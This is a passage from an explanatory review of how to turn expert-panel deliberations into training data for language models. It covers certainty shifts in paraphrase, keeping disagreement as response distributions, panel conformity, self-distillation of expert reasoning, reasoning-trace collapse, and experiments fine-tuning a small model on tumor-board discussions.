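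Losing an "um" may not matter much, because people hesitate when they are tired or looking for a word as well as when they doubt what they are saying. In the British meetings, hesitations and other interruptions to the flow of speech were 45% more common in the second half than in the first, which Soukup and colleagues link to fatigue. A model that treated every "um" as a sign of doubt would learn that boards become less sure of themselves as the meeting goes on.

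Words such as "probably" and "might" are better evidence of doubt, but language models often change them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. GPT-5.4, the model used for most of OpenTumorBoard, changed how certain the sentence sounded in 19.0% of cases and made it sound more certain in 16.2%. Another model turned a statement that lung disease might explain an unusual space behind the breastbone into a statement that it did. When five other models rewrote whole sections of reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of the sentences.

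The changes can also build up with repeated rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase, and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. A question in OpenTumorBoard may go through several rewrites, as a model extracts it, rewords it and removes a leak. The rule against adding content words wouldn't catch every change in certainty, because a model can also make a sentence sound more certain by deleting a word such as "probably".

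Instructing the model to preserve certainty helps only partly. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty of sentences from scientific papers, the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 51% to 40%. Developers can do more by storing the original words next to each rewritten version and checking the pairs in which the rewrite omits a "might" or "probably". If a surgeon's "we could probably operate" was rewritten as "the surgeon recommended an operation", they should restore the original.

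## Keeping conditions and disagreement in the data

Even with an accurate transcript, a developer can lose the experts' reasoning by reducing it to a single answer, such as the majority's choice. Noever (2024), in *Language Models and a Second Opinion Use Case*, tested language models on 183 difficult cases from Medscape, a website where doctors vote on the answers, and treated the most popular answer as correct. On the 25 most disputed questions, the leading answer had less than 1.2 times as many votes as the runner-up. The models matched the leading answer on only 44% of these questions, but the scoring counted the runner-up as wrong even though almost as many doctors had chosen it.

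Averages can hide a split. If three experts rate a treatment 5 out of 5 and three rate it 1, the average is 3, the same as if all six had rated it 3. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes an "Opposition Index" to identify items that divide people into opposing camps, and reports that models often underestimate it. Recording only that the panel reached consensus isn't much better, because whether a panel reaches consensus depends partly on the rating scale. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison of three scales in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least.

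Summaries can omit the conditions under which advice applies. For example, one principle in Speed and Metwally's published running guidance limits hard sessions on consecutive days to highly advanced athletes or short blocks of training, because of the risk of overtraining. A model that learned only "hard sessions on consecutive days can be useful" might give that advice to a beginner.

### Agreement under pressure

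A complete record can still misrepresent what the experts thought, because people often go along with a group. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated an experiment in which one participant judges the length of lines alongside five people secretly working for the researchers. Under pressure from the group, participants answered wrongly 33% of the time, and 25% when paid for correct answers. On political statements, 38% of answers conformed to the group's.

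Members of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) expert advisory committees used to vote one after another, explaining their votes as they went, but in 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 563 meetings and found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch.

Some of the earlier agreement was probably imitation. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that panelists did so in 9% of sequential votes. But *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* attributes most of the change to better discussions. Under the new rule, members covered a wider range of topics, directed more of their questions to each other and shared speaking time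 more equally. After the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the voting rule had no clear effect of its own. Their explanation is that members who can't watch their colleagues vote have more reason to ask for their views beforehand.

The committees' advice also seems to have improved. Fewer of the drugs they recommended later left the market over safety or effectiveness, or had a prominent "boxed" warning added to their labels. The comparison is between earlier and later years, so other changes at the FDA may have contributed.

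The order in which people speak may matter even when they vote at the same time. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that members of a medical device panel who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply copied earlier speakers. However, the study left out unanimous votes, where copying would be most complete.

Panelists in anonymous surveys don't see who said what, but they still learn what the majority thinks. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, organizers typically show them the group's average or median rating between rounds, often next to their own previous rating. Developers should keep each expert's rating from before any discussion or feedback, the later rating, and the expert's reason for any change, to help tell whether the expert was persuaded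 or conformed to the group.

### Facts that only one expert knows

In the prostate case described earlier, the board dropped its plan for more radiation because the radiation oncologist mentioned the patient's previous dose. If the oncologist had kept quiet, the transcript might have shown the specialists agreeing on radiation, and a model would have learned to recommend it.

Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" experiments. They give everyone in a group the same facts, which favor the worse of two options, and give individual members additional facts that favor the better one. The group can find the better option only if its members share these additional facts. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose the worse option even though the researchers gave members common goals and paid them for good choices.

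According to The Psychologist, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch analyzed 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that groups spent most of their time on information everyone already had. Groups that shared unique information tended to make better decisions, but groups that talked more tended to share less of it.

Organizers can ask each expert to write down the important facts and a first opinion before the meeting. If the notes contain something important that the experts never discussed in the meeting, the organizers can send the case back to the board or leave it out of the training data.

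### What a training example should contain

The table lists nine fields for a training example, with each filled in for an invented question about a new sleeping pill. It also shows what is in two existing datasets, OpenTumorBoard (Li and colleagues) and the hybrid Delphi study (Speed and Metwally).

| Field | Invented example | OpenTumorBoard | Hybrid Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should doctors offer the pill for up to four weeks? | Yes | Yes |
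| Facts known | Adults with chronic insomnia and no liver disease | Case summary and slides | General statements, not patients |
| Recommendation | Offer it | One conclusion per case | Principles merged from the panel |
| Conditions | Only if therapy for insomnia has failed | In the text of the conclusion | In the text of some principles |
| What would change the advice | Signs of dependency in a new trial | In some answers | No separate field |
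| Each expert's position | A to E agree, F is neutral | What speakers said, by role | Collected but unpublished |
| Reasons for dissent | F worries about driving the next morning | No separate label | Collected but unpublished |
| Evidence cited | Two four-week trials | In some answers | In unpublished reasons |
| Date | March 2026 | Link to the video | Year of publication |

Li and colleagues sorted the specialists' questions and answers into nine types. The "uncertainty" type covers missing information and how it would change the decision, and accounts for 339 of the 4,844 test questions. Another type covers agreement with a colleague, but none covers disagreement. To find dissent, a developer would have to search the discussions, and would still not know what the silent members thought.

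The instructions for scoring the models' conclusions also tell the model judge to consider the board's conditions but ignore hedging and acknowledged uncertainty. A model can therefore score well without learning when the board was unsure.

The Medscape cases include the share of doctors who chose each answer, which OpenTumorBoard lacks. But they don't include the voters' specialties, so nobody can tell, for example, whether dermatologists disagreed with other doctors about a rash.

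### One item with six ratings

Suppose the organizers had started with the vaguer statement "Doctors should offer this pill to adults with chronic insomnia." Four experts agree, one is neutral and one disagrees. The majority label is "agree", while the response distribution is 0.67 agree, 0.17 neutral and 0.17 disagree.

A common way to train a model on such answers is to lower its cross-entropy loss:

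H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the target share for answer k, qₖ is the probability the model assigns to it, and the sum covers all three answers. For the majority label, the target is 1 for "agree" and 0 for the others, so the loss is −log q for "agree". This loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of "agree" and reaches zero only at 100%. For the response distribution, the loss also includes the answers that the other two experts gave.

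| Model's probabilities (agree, neutral, disagree) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the response distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.41 | **0.87** |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.07 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | **0.02** | 1.55 |

The majority label rewards the model for moving from 67% to 98%, while the response distribution penalizes it heavily for doing so. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, explain why the best prediction is the distribution itself. The loss has two parts:

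H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The first part, entropy, measures how spread out the experts' answers are. It is 0.87 here, and training cannot reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts' answers, and it is zero only when the two match. In practice, a model trained on majority labels may stop short of certainty because similar items have different majorities, but training on this item alone would push it toward certainty.

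A language model produces text instead of three probabilities, but developers can still train it on the response distribution by turning the six votes into six training examples, with four ending in "agree", one in "neutral" and one in "disagree". The average loss over the six equals the loss for the response distribution. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that drawing one vote at random each time gives the same loss on average.

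Reinforcement learning can train a model to ignore the disagreement kept in the data. For example, four of six experts might answer "agree" while one chooses each of two other answers. If the reward is 1 for matching a randomly chosen expert and 0 otherwise, a model that always says "agree" earns 0.67 on average. A model that answers in the same proportions as the experts earns (4/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.50, so training pushes it toward the majority answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that language models are optimized to predict majority labels, especially when their training rewards answers that a program can check. Developers can avoid this by having the model state the whole distribution of answers and scoring that distribution.

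Even a perfect match to the distribution is unhelpful if the experts were answering different questions. Suppose the four who agreed had a few weeks of treatment in mind, the one who disagreed was thinking of years, and the neutral expert was thinking of both. The organizers add the duration and ask all six again:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the pill | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
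| Offer the pill for up to four weeks | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Offer the pill for more than a year | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.45 |

A model trained on the first statement would output that two-thirds of experts support the pill, regardless of how long the patient plans to take it. If trained on the other two statements, it could learn that nearly all experts support short-term use and nearly all oppose long-term use. The organizers need to ask again, though, because the original ratings don't show what the four supporters think about long-term use.

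In the hybrid Delphi study, sleep specialists gave mixed ratings to a real class of sleeping pills. Asking about short-term and long-term use separately might also have clarified those ratings.

### Why experts disagree

Adding a condition won't resolve every split. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied disagreement among people and models who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe. They distinguish mistakes, which call for better training and checks, from unclear instructions, which need rewriting, and from differing values, which call for a discussion of whose views should count. They argue that a majority vote mixes these up. Expert panels need similar distinctions:

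| Why the ratings differ | In the sleeping pill example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Some experts mean four weeks and others mean years | A separate item for each duration, with new ratings |
| Disagreement about the facts | All mean one year, but they interpret the same trial differently | The response distribution, each interpretation, and what result would settle the question |
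| Differing values | All expect the same effects, but some consider drowsiness a higher price to pay | The agreed facts, then the value judgment behind each position |
| Ignorance | Nobody has studied the pill for longer than a year | "Unknown", and the study that could answer the question |

When the experts differ over values, a model should describe the pill's effects and ask the patient how much drowsiness would bother them, rather than say that most experts would take the pill.

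A neutral rating makes it easy to mistake ignorance for a moderate opinion. Speed and Metwally describe the middle of their scale as "Neutral/Unsure", which could mean that the benefits and harms balance or that the expert doesn't know. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommendation to add a "no opinion" option. If the neutral expert in the first vote had chosen it, the distribution among experts with an opinion would have been 0.80 and 0.20.

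Experts' explanations are not always reliable evidence of why they disagree. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They inferred each annotator's rules from the labels, and their method predicted more than 80% of the labels given by AI models. A panel of six rating 20 items probably provides too little data for this, but organizers can test a stated reason by changing the question. For example, if an expert who cites long-term risks gives the same low rating when the question is limited to four weeks of treatment, the real objection is probably something else.

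Some experts are also stricter than others. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), lasting differences between annotators explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. Labeling each rating with a code for the expert who gave it would let developers recognize someone who rates everything harshly.

### Training on disagreement

Research on training with disagreement mostly concerns short labeling tasks, not expert advice. Singh and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on response distributions in three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging politeness and identifying objects in ambiguous images. Training on distributions reduced the KL divergence from people's answers by 32% on average, without reducing accuracy. The models' uncertainty also corresponded more closely to human disagreement.

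Making a model less certain about every item by the same amount doesn't give the same benefit as collecting more votes, because it doesn't teach the model which items people disagree about. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people. The correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of people's answers was 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with response distributions. Reducing certainty equally for every item left the correlation between 0.45 and 0.49.

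Kohli then repeated the training with fewer annotators. The table shows how much of the improvement from 100 annotators remained.

| Annotators per item | Matching the response distribution | Recognizing disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A panel of six would fall between the rows for five and ten, capturing most of the improvement in matching the distribution but perhaps only two-thirds of the improvement in recognizing disputed items. These estimates may be optimistic, because Kohli used all 100 annotators' answers to choose the best version of each model. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly finds that estimates of how polarized people are improve little beyond 20 annotators per item.

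When there are few votes, showing them to the model one at a time may help. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on 5 to 50 votes per image, and all three ways of doing this beat training on the vote fractions at every number of votes. But the differences were small, and with only five training runs per setting, none was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

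None of these experiments trained a model to write advice, and Singh and colleagues leave generative language models to future work, as does Kohli. It is therefore uncertain how well the numbers apply to deliberation records.

### What six experts can support

Six votes are weak evidence of what a whole profession thinks. Even if the experts were a random sample, four out of six agreeing would be compatible with anywhere from 22% to 96% of the profession agreeing (95% confidence interval). Unanimous votes are a particular problem because training on the response distribution then pushes the model toward certainty, just as training on a majority label does.

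One remedy is to add a fraction of a vote to every answer before calculating the shares. With a third of a vote for each of three answers, six votes out of six become 6.33 out of 7, or 90%. When Kohli tried this with ten annotators, the model matched the distribution almost as well as it did with 100. It did not become significantly better at recognizing disputed items, because the adjustment adds no information about them.

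With a small panel, the reasons members give are more useful than the vote split. Six votes are too few to show whether 10% or 40% of doctors object to the pill, but one dissenter can point out that it is dangerous for people who drive early in the morning.

Organizers can also collect more ratings for the items that need them, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* suggests. For example, six experts could rate every item, and another 14 could rate those on which the first six disagreed. This would still miss any dispute that doesn't show up among the first six.

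## Teaching a model from human-written reasoning

The simplest way to use the records is supervised fine-tuning on the experts' own words, but on hard problems this can make a model worse. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), Mendes, Park and Ritter fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on human solutions to 417 competition mathematics problems. The model got better at those problems but worse at new ones. Most research on this effect uses mathematics because researchers can check the answers automatically.

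### Why expert text is hard to learn from

Experts often leave out steps that their readers can supply. An expert who writes "by the quadratic formula, we obtain" omits the calculation because the reader can do it. Fine-tuning on text with skipped steps teaches the model to jump to the result without working it out. Medical records have the same gaps. When the radiation oncologist in the prostate case mentioned the earlier dose of 71.8 gray, the other specialists didn't need to hear why that ruled out more radiation. A model without their background might learn only to rule out more radiation when it sees a number around 70.

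Finished solutions, such as polished proofs, also leave out the dead ends reached along the way. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and the trace often shows it trying an approach, finding a mistake and going back. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that training on text so unlike the model's own reasoning can produce superficial imitation or memorization, especially in small models.

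The mismatch can arise even when another AI wrote the text. *WEASEL* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B to carry out tasks on websites. Training on 10,000 recorded steps, with reasoning traces from a different source, barely changed its success rate (16.4% before, 16.5% after). When Qwen3-8B rewrote the reasoning in its own style before training and kept the recorded actions, the rate was 18.2%. Also choosing the steps more carefully raised it to 21.2%.

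Expert records are also scarce, so developers are tempted to train on them many times. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared two copies of a model after the same amount of training, one on 579 worked solutions repeated about eight times each and the other on 4,480 solutions used once. Both solved about 95% of new problems. After further training on something else, the first copy fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the second did not drop. A developer with 611 tumor board cases could cause the same weakness and not notice until someone trains the model again.

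### Rewriting the expert's solution

Mendes and colleagues' remedy is to have the model rewrite each expert solution in its own style before learning from it. They call the method Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. It works as follows:

1. **Collect hard problems with solutions.** The 417 problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Qwen2.5 had failed each of them 32 times. Members of an online mathematics community had written the solutions. For Qwen3, the researchers used 669 olympiad problems with proofs from the website of a coach of the US team.
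2. **Set up a teacher.** The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that sees both the problem and the expert's solution. Its instructions are to derive everything from scratch, in its own words, and never to mention the solution.
3. **Write out the missing steps.** Qwen2.5's teacher could do this alone. Qwen3's teacher kept referring to the solution and corrected itself less often than usual. The researchers therefore had a student copy, which saw only the problem, propose each token. If the teacher gave that token a probability of at least 0.8, it stayed. Otherwise the teacher chose the token.
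4. **Set up a copy that takes shortcuts.** This copy sees the numbers and formulas from the expert's solution, plus the final answer if there is one, but none of the argument.
5. **Train the student.** Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's and away from those of the shortcut copy.

In symbols, the loss adds up the following over all the tokens of the rewritten solution:

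D(student ‖ teacher) − 0.1 × D(student ‖ shortcut copy)

Here D is the KL divergence. The second term is there because the teacher has access to the conclusion and sometimes forces a calculation to reach it. The shortcut copy does this more often, so the tokens it favors are suspect.

For Qwen3, the researchers stopped each rewritten solution after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so the model learned only from the beginnings of expert-guided solutions.

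### What the rewriting gained

The table shows the percentage of new problems that Qwen2.5 solved in one attempt, or at least once in 128 attempts. The last column is for a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems, with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Attempts | Before training | DAIL | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | 1 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
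| | 128 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | 1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| | 128 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | 1 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| | 128 | 33.5 | 37.8 | 32.8 |

DAIL helped only when the model had many attempts. That is useful in mathematics, where a program can pick out the right answer. A doctor who asks whether a frail patient should have chemotherapy has no such program, so 128 different recommendations would not help. DAIL hardly changed the single-attempt results, which are closer to the doctor's situation.

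Two simpler methods made the model worse. One fine-tuned it on the original solutions. The other showed it only the final answer and trained it on the reasoning it then wrote itself. The failure of the second method suggests that the experts' arguments helped, but DAIL also used a different loss, which may explain part of the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions produced a model that did very well on the training problems but generalized poorly.

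Mendes and colleagues also tried the method on HealthBench, a set of health questions where a model judge scores the answers. They used 1,529 examples, and the teacher saw the grading criteria as well as the expert's answer. On a harder set of questions, the overall score stayed at 0.16. The score for context awareness, which is relevant to conditional advice, rose from 0.00 to 0.09, but the instruction-following score fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

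The model also has to be fairly capable already. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, solved 24% of BeyondAIME problems in 128 attempts both before and after the training.

### Whose reasons the model learns

When a model fills in the steps an expert skipped, the reasons it adds may not be the expert's. This matters little in mathematics, where a step's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. It matters more with deliberation records, because the developer wanted the experts' own reasons.

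Twenty-two prostate cancer specialists answered "Yes, but only in selected patients" when asked about removing lymph nodes. A teacher model told to fill the gaps would have to decide which patients they meant, and might write that the operation suits men with a high PSA. That could be sensible advice, but nobody knows whether any of the 22 had it in mind. The student would then learn the teacher's guess as expert opinion. Because the teacher's instructions forbid any mention of the expert's solution, a reader of the rewritten text couldn't tell which parts the teacher had added.

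The additions would probably also resemble what the model already writes. A model like Gemini, which never cited experience, practicality or timing in the insomnia comparison, would tend to fill an expert's gaps with published evidence and general principles, which would obscure the reasons that made the record worth collecting. The web-browsing study went further by replacing all the recorded reasoning and keeping only the action, an approach that would discard everything in a panel's record except the verdict.

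Rewriting can also remove doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model 100 hard mathematics problems and counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "might" in its answers. The average answer had 183 such words when the model worked alone and 9 when it could see a full solution, including the reasoning. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written alone and another copy on 800 it had written with the solution in view. The table shows both copies' scores on the 2024 AIME.

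| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% |
| Trained on answers written without help | 51.0% |
| Trained on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% |

Every answer in both training sets was correct. The model got worse because it learned to write as if it already knew the solution, which gave it little practice at noticing its own mistakes. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that such training can work when the problems are all similar but hurts performance on unfamiliar ones, which is where a model trained on expert panels is supposed to help.

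How much of a solution the model sees makes a difference. When it saw only the short final write-up, without the reasoning behind it, it still used 160 of the doubtful words per answer. A brief expert justification may therefore do less harm than a complete worked answer.

A developer who rewrites records should mark every sentence the model added, so that the experts can check a sample and delete reasons they don't accept. If a record refers only to "selected patients", the rewritten version should include a statement that the panel did not say which patients.

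### Reasoning that disappears or never finishes

Fine-tuning can also make a reasoning model stop producing reasoning traces, the separate sections where it normally reasons. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry questions. Each training answer gave an explanation and then a conclusion, but its reasoning trace was empty or missing. In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry answers with a complete trace fell to zero. Both models' accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss of the traces.

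The loss spread to other subjects. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B now reasoned in only 60% of its answers. It got 80% of all problems right, and 98% of those where it reasoned. Some of that difference may be because it reasoned on easier problems, but the pattern suggests that it could still reason well and no longer did so reliably.

This is a risk for anyone who uses a panel's written conclusion as the target answer. The explanations in the chemistry answers didn't protect the models' own reasoning. Twist and colleagues found that leaving the empty reasoning section out of the loss often helps, because training then no longer rewards the model for leaving it blank. In a third model, Llama-R1-8B, this kept reasoning in 54% to 62% of chemistry answers, compared with none under its default training format. Filling the section with traces from GPT-5-mini kept the share near 100%.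 The same traces failed with a fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, which produced complete reasoning for only 22% of the mathematics problems.

A model can keep reasoning after training without having learned anything. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a similar exclusion on a model that decides whether to intervene. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions were no better than before training.

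Clinical models can have the opposite problem and reason without reaching an answer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 31B on 10,122 worked answers about maternal and child health. They gave it 434 cases with a limit of 3,000 tokens each. In 93 cases (21%) it produced no usable diagnosis, nearly always because it ran into the limit. Yet in 75 of the 93 it had already named a diagnosis in its reasoning. In one case it kept settling on gastroschisis, a birth defect in which the bowel lies outside the body, and then reconsidering.

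The cases came in pairs with similar symptoms but different diagnoses, and the model had to get both right. It did so for 52% of pairs when it answered immediately and 44% when it reasoned first. A further prompt to finish, given whenever the model had failed to answer, raised the 44% to 61%, so reasoning helped only with that prompt.

Adewuyi and colleagues found almost the same failure rate after a later round of reinforcement learning, so that stage didn't cause the failures. The fine-tuning may have caused them, because training texts were cut off at 1,024 tokens and longer examples may have lost their endings. But the researchers didn't test the original Gemma in the same way, so the problem could predate the fine-tuning. Because a language model wrote the training examples, the result is also not evidence about human-written text.

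The length limit is especially worth checking for tumor board transcripts. The median case in OpenTumorBoard has 17 minutes of talk, or about 2,500 words at 150 words a minute. A limit of 1,024 tokens would cut more than half of that, including the decision.

### Dialogue against monologue

There is some evidence for keeping a transcript as a dialogue, though a developer might prefer to condense a long one into a single line of argument. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared training on dialogues with training on monologues, using a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

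A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, wrote solutions to the same 500 training problems in both forms. In the dialogues, two to four characters with different personalities questioned and corrected one another before agreeing. The researchers fine-tuned small models on one form or the other, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format. The table shows accuracy during reinforcement learning.

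| Model | Training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

Both groups had trained on the same problems and correct answers, so the form of the solutions made the difference. For Qwen, the advantage was mainly a head start, since a copy with no fine-tuning eventually caught up, reaching about 58% by step 250. That copy's output also began to include questions and objections to its own ideas, although nothing rewarded either. The Llama model trained on monologues was still far behind at step 150.

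It isn't clear that the benefit came from having several speakers. In the published example dialogue, the characters make a mistake and correct it, while the matching monologue goes straight to the answer. A monologue that included mistakes and corrections might have worked just as well.

The dialogues also lacked much of what makes a real panel valuable. One model wrote every part, so no character could supply a fact the others didn't have, the way the radiation oncologist did. Anyone can verify the puzzle's answers, but specialists often have to decide without knowing who is right. Much of a panel's job is to reconcile competing ideas, and the untuned Qwen model learned to raise such ideas but hardly became more likely to reconcile them.

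Kim, Lai and colleagues found some carryover to another subject. Models trained on the puzzle dialogues later learned to spot false political headlines faster than models without that training. Experiments on real transcripts, such as Li and colleagues' work with tumor boards, could test whether human discussions have the same effect.

### Manner and judgment

A model can learn to question itself, as careful reasoners do, without acquiring an expert panel's judgment, such as knowing that training to failure can suit an advanced lifter but not a beginner. Imitating the style of careful reasoning may not even help. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes a model that copied the habit of frequently switching approach from its training traces, which may have kept it from reaching correct solutions.

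*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a model can learn a lot from the structure of reasoning traces. In experiments that altered the traces before training, deleting steps, inserting steps from other problems or putting steps in the wrong order hurt accuracy far more than changing the content within the steps. Probably the model already knew enough mathematics and the traces mostly taught it how to organize an answer. If deliberation records did the same, that would be a poor result, because they are meant to supply content the model lacks.

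A similar experiment could separate the two. Suppose the records contain these invented recommendations:

- "Train to failure on single-muscle exercises, but only with advanced lifters."
- "Keep the same program for two months, but only with beginners."

The researchers would make a second set of records by swapping the conditions, so that beginners are advised to train to failure and advanced lifters to keep the same program. Both sets would contain the same conditions equally often, and a model trained on either should sound equally careful, but only the original set would link each condition to the right advice. The researchers would have to move any explanation of a condition along with it, or the text would reveal the original pairing. They should swap conditions only within one subject so that the altered records still read naturally.

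The researchers would then compare three copies of a model: one trained on the real records, one trained on the shuffled records and one trained on neither. The test questions would come in pairs that differ only in the condition, such as whether an exercise is for a beginner or an advanced lifter. A copy would score on a pair only if both answers matched the panel's. Readers who hadn't seen the panel's answers would separately rate how careful each copy sounded.

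| Result on the question pairs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Real records beat both shuffled records and no training | The model learned some of the panel's judgment |
| Real and shuffled records do equally well, and both beat no training | The form of the records helped the model use what it already knew |
| All three do equally well, but the trained copies sound more careful | The model learned only the manner |
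| Shuffled records do worse than no training, and real records do no better | The model can learn conditions from records but gained nothing from the real ones |

Without the untrained copy, harm from false conditions could look like a benefit from true ones. Some pairs should reword questions from the training records to test whether the model learned them, and others should cover questions that are new to it to test whether the learning carries over.

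The experiment would need more data than any single panel described so far has produced. If models got 75% of pairs right after training on the real records and 60% after training on the shuffled ones, researchers would need about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if the copies tend to fail on the same questions. The strength study had 94 items with conditional consensus, and the researchers would need some of those for training.

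## What training on tumor board discussions gained

Training on recorded tumor board discussions made a small model slightly better at predicting what the boards decided. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion adjustable weights that reads images as well as text. They trained it on 366 OpenTumorBoard cases and tested it on 184 cases from other meetings. Its score for agreement with the real board's conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.58 before training to 1.67 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.86 after further training with reinforcement learning. The best large models scored 2.78 without this training.

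### How the experiment worked

The model received a case summary and the slides, and had to write out a whole meeting followed by a conclusion of two to four sentences. Fine-tuning used the recorded discussion and the board's conclusion as the target text, with 50 passes through the training cases.

Reinforcement learning started from the model after ten of those passes. At each step, the model wrote 16 simulated meetings for each of four cases. Each meeting received a reward, and training made the model more likely to write the meetings that scored above the average for their case. Li and colleagues kept the version with the highest reward on the validation cases. By then the model had written about 27,500 meetings.

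If the fine-tuned model that scored 1.67 had been through all 50 passes, some of the later gain may come from starting reinforcement learning at an earlier point in fine-tuning, since 40 more passes over 366 cases could have made the model worse.

To test each version, a model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read the simulated conclusion alongside the real one and gave a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
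| 1 | Reverses the board's main recommendation or makes none |
| 2 | Makes a recommendation, but the patient's care would take a meaningfully different course |
| 3 | Keeps the overall plan but gets a substantive part of it wrong |
| 4 | Differs only in minor ways |
| 5 | Keeps every decision and every important condition |

With an average of 1.86, the trained model still usually proposed a different course of care from the board's.

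Li and colleagues also asked nine of the untrained models individual questions from the real meetings and scored the answers on a similar five-point scale. The table shows both sets of scores.

| Model | Whole meeting | Single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.78 | not tested |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.78 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.57 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.53 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.53 | not tested |
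| Gemma 4 31B | 2.52 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.41 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.39 | 3.43 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.20 | 3.02 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.15 | 2.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.10 | 2.97 |
| Meditron3-70B | 1.93 | 3.01 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning** | **1.86** | not tested |
| HuatuoGPT-3-32B | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuning only** | **1.67** | not tested |
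| **Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained** | **1.58** | not tested |
| MedReason-8B | 1.43 | 2.09 |

Twelve of the 14 untrained models beat the trained one. A hospital would gain much more by switching to a larger model than by training this small one. Li and colleagues did not train a larger model, so it is unclear whether training on the discussions would improve one that already scores 2.78.

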